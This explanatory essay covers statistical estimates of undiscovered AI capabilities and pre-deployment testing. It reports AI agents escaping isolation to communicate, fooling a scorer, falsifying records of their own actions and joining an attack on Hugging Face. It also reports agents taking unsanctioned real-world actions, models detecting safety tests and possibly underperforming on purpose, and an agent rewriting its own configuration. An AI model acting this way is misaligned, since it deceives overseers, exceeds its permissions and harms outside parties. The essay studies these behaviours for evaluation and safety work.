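Let f₁ and f₂ be the numbers of kinds seen exactly once and exactly twice. In expected values, the number of unseen kinds is at least f₁²/(2f₂), with equality when all kinds are equally common. For Shakespeare's vocabulary, this gives a lower bound of about 23,800 unseen words.

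Suppose a developer labels 1,000 episodes and finds 60 kinds of behaviour, of which 12 appear once and 6 appear twice. The estimated missing mass is 12/1,000, or 1.2%, so the developer can expect a new kind about once every 83 episodes. Chao's formula gives 12²/(2 × 6) = 12, so at least 12 kinds are probably still undiscovered.

Both estimates are uncertain. The standard error of the missing mass is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 0.5 percentage points. A common small-sample correction to Chao's formula, f₁(f₁ − 1)/(2(f₂ + 1)), lowers that estimate from 12 to about 9.

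These formulas can show how much remains undiscovered, which a clean record for each individual behaviour cannot. In the earlier example of 10,000 behaviours that each occur on one task in 100,000, about 1,044 would appear once and 61 twice in 11,746 independent tests. The formulas would then give a missing mass of 8.9% and about 8,900 unseen behaviours, both correct.

### Discovery curves

A discovery curve plots the number of kinds found against the number of episodes. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, which treats software testing as a search for species, extends such curves with a formula from ecology. If U kinds are still unseen after n episodes, the expected number of new ones in the next m episodes is

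U × [1 − (1 − f₁/(nU + f₁))^m].

If U equals Chao's bound of 12, the developer should find about 8 new kinds in the next 1,000 episodes, and the curve should eventually flatten at 72.

The same data also fit a curve that never flattens. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, study cases in which the probability of the j-th most common kind falls in proportion to j^(−α). The number of kinds found then grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so the cost of finding D kinds grows as D^α. If α is 5 among the rarer kinds, about a fifth of the kinds found so far should have appeared once, which matches the 12 out of 60. The two curves nearly agree at first and then separate:

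| Episodes | Kinds found if 12 were left | Kinds found under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 68 | 69 |
| 10,000 | 72 | 95 |
| 32,000 | 72 | 120 |

Böhme notes that ecologists normally advise against extrapolating a curve beyond twice the original sample size. A flattening curve is therefore weak evidence that a survey is nearly complete.

### Software testing as species discovery

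A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see whether any make it crash. Böhme treats each input as an animal and the path it takes through the program's code as its species. He ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many web browsers use to read images.

After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared once and 70 twice. The missing mass was therefore about 7 in a million, or one new path for every 142,000 inputs. AFL had found no crashes. A new kind of crash would count as a new path, so 7 in a million is also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input would reveal one. A developer could estimate the same kind of limit for new dangerous behaviours in an agent if observers reliably gave every dangerous behaviour its own label.

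The estimated total number of paths changed a good deal during the week:

| Time | Paths found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 4,944 | about 6,370 |
| 24 hours | about 5,090 | about 5,200 |
| 1 week | 5,392 | 5,408 |

Chao's formula is meant to give a lower bound, yet the estimate after 12 hours was almost 1,000 paths higher than the estimate after a week. The discovery curve from the first 12 hours predicted about 370 new paths in the next 12 hours, but AFL found only about 150. A likely reason is that AFL doesn't sample independently. It builds new inputs from earlier ones that reached new paths, so a path that was rare at first can quickly become common.

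Adaptive sampling can also make forecasts too low. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The actual figure was 83.3%, which Böhme attributes to the way AFL adapts. Most of his other forecasts were within a percentage point of the actual figure.

### Surveys of language models

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked nine language models thousands of times to list mathematical theorems or human diseases. They checked the answers against databases, merged different names for the same item, and used a smoothed form of Good–Turing to predict how many more items would appear if they collected 100 times as many answers. GPT-3.5 named 868 theorems and GPT-4o named 702, but the estimated totals were 1,064 for GPT-3.5 and 1,189 for GPT-4o.

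The method did well when Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted it from the rest, but those tests extended the sample at most threefold. Extending it a hundredfold is much riskier. For the small model Mistral-7B, the method estimated a total of 1,723 diseases of particular parts of the body but only 1,276 diseases of all kinds. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, because the second group includes the first.

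In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to prompts, to estimate how well the best possible prompt, even one nobody had tried, could convey a concept to a model. They collected short instructions that change a model's behaviour, such as "no filler words", from web pages, a language model's suggestions and the edits of an automatic prompt optimiser. They used Chao's formula to estimate how many instructions were still missing, then extrapolated the trend from the instructions they had found to estimate how much the missing ones would improve the prompt.

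When they tested this method on earlier stages of their own searches, its predictions eight instructions ahead had a median error of about 0.02. They acknowledge that the draws are not fully independent, because each source supplies its instructions in a batch. The estimate also covers only what those sources would eventually produce, just as an estimate from an XLand agent's episodes covers only behaviour that the sampled worlds, goals and co-players can bring out.

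Automated Capability Discovery, in which one model sets tasks for another, gives a rougher indication of how much remains undiscovered. After 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o, about 20% of proposed tasks still counted as new. Lu and colleagues kept 1,330 tasks, or 27% of all proposals, so the rate at the end was not far below the average. The survey was evidently unfinished, since another 1,000 rounds at the 20% rate would have added about 200 tasks.

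The 20% figure does not measure the share of GPT-4o's capabilities that remained undiscovered, and it is not a Good–Turing estimate. A Good–Turing estimate requires counts of how often each kind appeared, but this system discarded proposals that were too similar to earlier ones. The examiner also saw part of the archive and had instructions to propose something new, which probably kept the rate high. The system also counted tasks, and several new tasks can require the same already-known skill.

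A developer could get a Good–Turing estimate by having the examiner propose tasks without seeing the archive, keeping all the repeats, and sorting the proposals into kinds. The estimate would still reflect the tasks the examiner tends to write, which may differ from what the model can do.

### Dependent episodes and changing agents

Good–Turing assumes that episodes are independent. *Just Wing It* (2024) shows that when each observation tends to repeat the previous one, the estimate can stay wrong however much data there is. Suppose a developer records 100 episodes, and 12 of them each show a kind of behaviour that appears in no other episode. The estimated missing mass is then about 12%. If the developer cuts each episode into ten clips that all show the same behaviour, each of those 12 kinds appears ten times, so f₁ and the estimate both fall to zero.

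The developer can avoid this by counting each kind at most once per episode and clearing the agent's memory between episodes. *Just Wing It* also develops an estimator for sequences where such repetition is unavoidable.

The method also assumes that the agent stays the same, which is a bigger problem in open-ended training. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, box surfing appeared about 270 million games after ramp defence. A sample taken late in that period could easily have contained no rare strategies, giving an estimated missing mass of zero shortly before a new strategy emerged. The estimate might have been correct for the agents at the time, but it would not have covered strategies they developed with further training.

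Combining episodes from many checkpoints does not solve this, because the estimate then describes a mixture that includes behaviours the current agent no longer shows. Avestimehr and colleagues recommend a simpler measure when a list of earlier discoveries exists. The developer samples new episodes from the current agent and calculates the share that show something not on the list. If 20 out of 1,000 do, the estimate is 2%. This works however the agent has changed since the list was made, but the developer has to repeat it after each stage of training.

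### What counts as a kind

Ecologists have fairly settled rules for telling species apart, but developers have no such rules for behaviour. One person might label every throw "throwing an object", while another separates throwing slabs from throwing cubes. The same 1,000 episodes can therefore give very different results:

| Labelling | Kinds | Seen once | Seen twice | Missing mass | Unseen kinds, at least |
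|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 12 | 6 | 1.2% | 12 |
| Merged: 8 of the rarest kinds become part of common ones | 52 | 4 | 6 | 0.4% | 1.3 |
| Split: 32 common kinds each lose a rare variant | 92 | 40 | 10 | 4.0% | 80 |

In the split version, 28 of the new variants appear once and four appear twice. The agent is the same, but the estimated missing mass is ten times as high as in the merged version, and the estimated number of unseen kinds is 60 times as high.

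In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) use data from wearable motion sensors to measure the total probability of situations that appear fewer than a chosen number of times. When they divided 14 activities by the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, first into 44 situations and then into 78, this probability rose each time.

With still finer categories, situations that appeared fewer than five times held about 95% of the probability. Pal and colleagues found almost the same figure in 275 hospital admissions and see the match as evidence of a general problem in machine learning. It is weak evidence, because both figures depend on how finely the researchers chose to divide their data. The researchers also estimated each situation's probability from how often it appeared, which assigns a probability of zero to any situation that never appeared.

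Labelling mistakes can also distort the estimate. If a careless labeller gives ten ordinary episodes ten unique names, f₁ rises from 12 to 22 and the estimated missing mass from 1.2% to 2.2%. A developer should therefore set the labelling rules in advance, check every kind that appears only once, and report the estimate at more than one level of detail.

### Rare but harmful capabilities

The most serious limitation, which would remain even with perfect labels and independent episodes, is that missing mass weights each kind by how often it occurs. A capability that appears in one episode in a million adds only 0.0001 percentage points to the missing mass. The 1,000 episodes in the example would have a 0.1% chance of containing it, but if the agent then ran for 10 million episodes in use, the capability would appear about ten times.

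It is also hard to estimate a very small missing mass with a small relative error. If no kind appears exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, whether the true value is one in a million or one in a billion. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of the missing mass is consistent without some assumption about how the probabilities are distributed.

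A latent capability may add nothing to the estimate of what remains undiscovered. If an agent shows it only when given a particular goal, and the sample never includes that goal, the capability has zero probability of appearing in the sample. Someone who wants the capability could still set that goal every time.

Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying each kind's probability by a weight for the harm it could do. With a weight of 1 for ordinary behaviour, the example's missing mass of 1.2% contributes 0.012. A capability that occurs once in a million episodes but is a million times as harmful contributes 1, which is more than 80 times as much. But nobody can assign a weight to something they have not thought of. The weights in Pal and colleagues' own example are for activities already in their data, such as walking and falling.

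Spangher and colleagues have a similar problem with prompts, because an undiscovered instruction could have an unexpectedly large effect. They tried to estimate the size of such effects from the largest they had seen, but could not get a usable fit.

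## Assessing foundation models before deployment

A foundation model is a large network, such as GPT or Claude, that learns from broad data and can then do many kinds of task. Before releasing a new one, the developer lists dangerous capabilities, decides what level of each would call for stronger safeguards, and tests whether the model has reached that level. The developer can't set a threshold for a capability it hasn't thought of, and often has no test for it either.

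### Naming the dangers in advance

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" threshold and a more serious "Critical" one. A model reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a complete new attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have frameworks based on capability thresholds.

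In 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for its upcoming model Astra, so it expanded the testing of its safeguards. This rule is cautious because the company prepares for a capability unless it can show that the model lacks it. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach that level, so a dangerous capability doesn't necessarily prevent a release.

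OpenAI's 2025 framework has "research categories", such as long-range autonomy and deliberate underperformance, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet qualify for tracking. One condition for tracking is that OpenAI can measure the capability. Somebody therefore has to name a capability before it enters the framework, and find a way to measure it before it gets a threshold.

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control. They must also look for other serious risks, and their evaluations must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours and emergent properties. This comes close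 to requiring a search for unplanned capabilities, but the code sets no minimum coverage for that search.

Outside evaluators mostly work from named risks too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has studied more than 30 frontier systems and organises this work by domains such as cyber, chemistry and biology. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes voluntary US guidance from October 2026 that recommends independent testing. The guidance focuses mainly on keeping models from escaping their test environments.

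### A network with no planted route

AISI's hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, shows what a threat-based test can achieve. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences, and nobody planted a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

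The models had the goal of gaining administrative control of the company's research systems, but no advice on how to do it. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in any of its earlier simulated networks.

Hacking is not an unplanned capability here under the definition used so far, because AISI had listed it for testing, but it may still be one that nobody aimed for. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking skills increasingly arise as a by-product of general progress in areas such as programming and autonomy. Zero Energy specified the danger but not the method, so it could reveal methods its designers had not foreseen. The XLand ramp task worked similarly.

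The result may overstate or understate what the models can do. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders responded to the attack, and one of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI expects that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

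The change from no successes to nothing but successes looks abrupt partly because Zero Energy rewards only a complete solution. The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on graded sets of tasks, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows a large but less dramatic improvement:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
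| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | No runs | Every completed run |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy but solved 17% of Irregular's hard challenges. A developer who knew only about the failure could not have told how close the next model might be to succeeding. Tests that give credit for partial success provide earlier warning.

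An evaluation's budget matters as much as its scoring. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 50 million tokens would have stopped at least half of its runs early, and AISI would have recorded them as failures. The number of attempts also matters. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier AISI network, but AISI reported that it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. At that success rate, a single attempt would miss the capability 70% of the time.

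### Agents that were supposed to be alone

Zero Energy measures what one agent can do. No test of a single agent could have measured what happened in OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files over an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by a team from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a contractor from Redwood Research.

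A fault in the tests made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and these agents worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. METR concluded that the group reached milestones its members could not have reached alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it.

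GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models in this experiment. Its failures on Zero Energy occurred when a single copy worked alone. A customer who runs hundreds of copies at once may have a more capable system, so a pre-deployment assessment could include tests in which many copies work on one problem.

The 3/n limit and the Good–Turing estimate also become less reliable when agents communicate, because both assume independent trials. If 1,200 agents share their ideas, they may all try whatever the first few suggested and provide little more evidence than a few dozen separate runs.

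The messages leave little doubt that the agents communicated, but the evidence about their reasons is weaker. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, had more than a thousand very long transcripts to study, and relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had also falsified the record of its own actions, though always on a small scale.

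The same month, AISI was similarly surprised when its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine cybersecurity test. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. If every run carried the same risk, a test of only ten runs would have had about a 43% chance of showing no such action. The test recorded whether agents could solve a security challenge, so the warning came from a measurement outside it, as in many older stories of accidental discovery.

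AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the tighter limits on internet access and the live monitoring that AISI introduced before resuming most of its evaluations. Both changes make unplanned capabilities harder to find. Agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it, and the more a test restricts agents, the fewer of their abilities it can reveal.

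### Models that suspect a test

The test recognition that Anthropic tried to reduce in Petri also affects pre-release assessments. When AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees the same tendency in its models. Constantin's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (2026) describes similar findings by Neo Research about Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

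The 96% counts how often the model raised the possibility, which is different from how often it changed its behaviour. To see how much the difference could matter, let s be the share of cases in which a model suspects a test, and b the rate at which it misbehaves when it doesn't. In the worst case, a suspicious model never misbehaves, and the overall rate is

(1 − s) × b.

Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of the tests it is given, never misbehaves when it suspects one, and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. Testers would then see misbehaviour in 0.2% of their tests. If the model suspected a test in only 10% of real conversations, it would misbehave in 4.5% of them, more than 20 times as often. If it were as suspicious in real use as in testing, the two rates would be equal. Developers therefore need to know how often a model suspects a test in ordinary use before they can tell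 how misleading their results are.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested undermines tests of capability less than tests of propensity. A model that breaks into a simulated network has shown that it can, whether or not it believed the network was real. But its failures are harder to interpret, because it could have underperformed on purpose. Similarly, the digital organisms that Ofria and Wilke studied stopped replicating whenever they were in the test environment.

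More realistic tests should help, since models can recognise a test when its tools and data don't fit together. OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour. Monitoring internal use is particularly valuable because the tasks are real, so a model that suspects it is being tested would be wrong.

### What carries over from game-playing agents

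Several lessons from agents like XLand's apply directly to language models, including the need to test checkpoints as well as the finished model. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement-learning runs and whether it emerged suddenly. Investigators can answer these questions properly only if the developer saved checkpoints during those runs.

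One precaution is to try hard to bring out a skill before concluding that it is absent. Fine-tuning on a single example has been enough to recover skills that researchers had hidden in a model. Missing information can also hide a skill. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 70 text games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of them. When the researchers gave it a short description of each game's rules, with no advice on strategy, it won 69.

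The low score was a fair measure of how well Gemini discovered the rules, which is what the games test, but it would have been a poor guide to what Gemini could do for someone who already knew them. Similarly, a model could fail a test of a dangerous skill on its own but succeed once an expert supplies a few missing facts. A developer could check for this by repeating failed tests with those facts in the prompt.

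For language models too, fixed tests allow a fair comparison between one model and the next, while open search can find skills that those tests leave out. A search that finds nothing means little unless the developer reports what the search covered. A useful report would give the source of the tasks, the number of independent runs, the token limit and which safeguards were active. It could also give a Good–Turing estimate of how often further runs on similar tasks would show a new kind of behaviour.

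The XLand agent's goals combined about 200 physical relations, whereas a tester can ask a language model for almost anything in plain words. This makes a suspected skill easy to check, but the tester also has far more requests to choose from.

Language models learned from human writing, so lists of human occupations, exams and crimes offer a reasonable first guess at their skills. No such list existed for XLand. But a language model's training data may include a test or its solution. The data probably also includes writing about AI safety testing, which XLand agents could not read, and this may be part of why language models recognise tests so readily.

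### Varied training and general strategies

Developers now train language models on large numbers of generated environments, so it matters which habits this training produces. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. A trait is any recognisable feature of a model's behaviour, such as checking its work or looking for ways to please its grader.

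A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If z is the strength of a trait in one individual and w is the number of offspring it leaves, the average strength of the trait changes from one generation to the next by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄,

where bars mark averages. The first term covers selection: the trait spreads if individuals that have it leave more offspring. The second covers changes between parents and offspring. In a language model, the answers it writes during training take the place of individuals, and reinforcement takes the place of offspring. Because the first term is a covariance, a trait can spread just by accompanying success, even if it contributes nothing. This is one way for a model to acquire habits that nobody chose.

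The paper tested this on features of a model's internal activity while the model learned to solve maths word problems. Training changed only the later layers, so the features measured in layer 12 could not themselves change, which removed the second term. Over 20 training steps, a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, but the size of the change varied. The features' frequencies also levelled off while the model's accuracy kept rising, so monitoring only those features would have missed part of the improvement.

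Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. In a simplified example, training lasts a million episodes. A narrow trick raises the reward by 0.3 points per episode but works in only one environment, while a general strategy raises it by 0.05 points everywhere. With a single environment, the trick can add 300,000 points over training and the strategy only 50,000. With 1,000 equally common environments, the trick can add only 300 points, while the strategy can still add 50,000. Each environment may have its own trick, but the model gets only 1,000 episodes to learn it. In this example, the general strategy adds more than any one trick once there are more than six environments.

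The XLand agent's habit of trial and error looks like such a strategy, since it worked in many different worlds. The effort OpenAI's agents put into understanding their scorer also looks like one. Both cases fit the prediction, but they don't test it, because nobody has compared these agents with others given the same amount of training on less varied tasks.

A strategy also has to appear before training can favour it. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), small models learned from example games in which the usual tool normally worked but switching to another was sometimes better. When 1 in 23 of the example decisions was a switch, 9 out of 10 runs in one set learned to switch during reinforcement learning. When switches were rarer, reinforcement learning instead strengthened the habit of using the usual tool. A generator with many environments gives a model more chances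 to find a useful general strategy, but doesn't guarantee that it will find one.

The prediction is partly good news for testers, because a strategy that works nearly everywhere should show up in a moderate sample of tasks, unlike a trick that works in one environment out of thousands. But the model may also apply the general strategy in situations that no generator or tester produced. Testers who find such a strategy should therefore check whether the model uses it in settings unlike the training environments, especially where it could do harm.

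### How much must be known before release

Some researchers think open-ended systems need a different kind of assurance. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, distinguish between what the designers want, what the search process rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward usually translates the designers' goal directly, but in open-ended search it is often a guess about which conditions will produce interesting results. Evolution selected only for survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence and people who use birth control to avoid reproducing. Because so many steps separate the starting conditions from the outcome, a small change at the start may have unpredictable effects.

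Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), draw a practical conclusion: researchers must address these risks before large-scale deployment. They argue that a safety certificate for such a system can expire. Let R_t(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from a product A of the system, and ε the highest acceptable level. Certification fails if, for some later times t′ < t*,

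R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε.

Under this definition, the earlier product looks safe and the later one looks too risky. The argument needs a more serious case than this, because both estimates use what the observer knows at time t. An observer who can already see that the later product looks too risky can put an expiry date on the certificate. It is more worrying if the later product also looks safe at time t and its danger becomes clear only when it arrives.

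Under company frameworks, developers instead test for the dangers that matter most, leave a safety margin, and monitor the system after release. The best argument for this approach is that nobody can list everything a model can do, so a rule requiring a complete list would forbid every release. The named categories also describe harms rather than methods, which is why Zero Energy could detect an attack route that nobody had planned. The weights of a released language model normally stay fixed until the next version, so a test result stays valid longer than it would for an agent that is still training.

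Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet in wide use, but point out that agents with memory can already change after release without any change to their weights. In one case they cite, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, so a test of the original agent would no longer have described its behaviour. People noticed the change in behaviour only two weeks later.

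Safety margins are also hard to set. AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too. A margin of two doublings would last 16 months at the first rate but only about 9 at the second. More fundamentally, a developer can only set a margin for a capability it already measures.

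That leaves monitoring, which is the strongest part of the case for release, because real use can reveal behaviours too rare to appear in tests. If a monitor catches each occurrence of such a behaviour with probability d, the average number it misses before it first catches one is

(1 − d)/d.

A monitor with a 90% chance of catching each occurrence will miss an average of 0.11 occurrences before its first catch, and one with a 10% chance will miss nine. Either number may be tolerable if people can repair the harm. If the harm could kill many people, even a perfect monitor would have to block the action in time, because an alarm afterwards would be too late.

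AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Tools that read a model's internal activity may partly make up for this.

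Threat-based testing with monitoring is therefore easiest to defend when a model has fixed weights and runs on the developer's own computers, where the developer can restrict or withdraw it, and when the possible harms are repairable. The case for knowing more before release is strongest for models whose weights people can download, because the developer can't recall them, and for agents that keep learning, because their test results start to go out of date as soon as they are in use.
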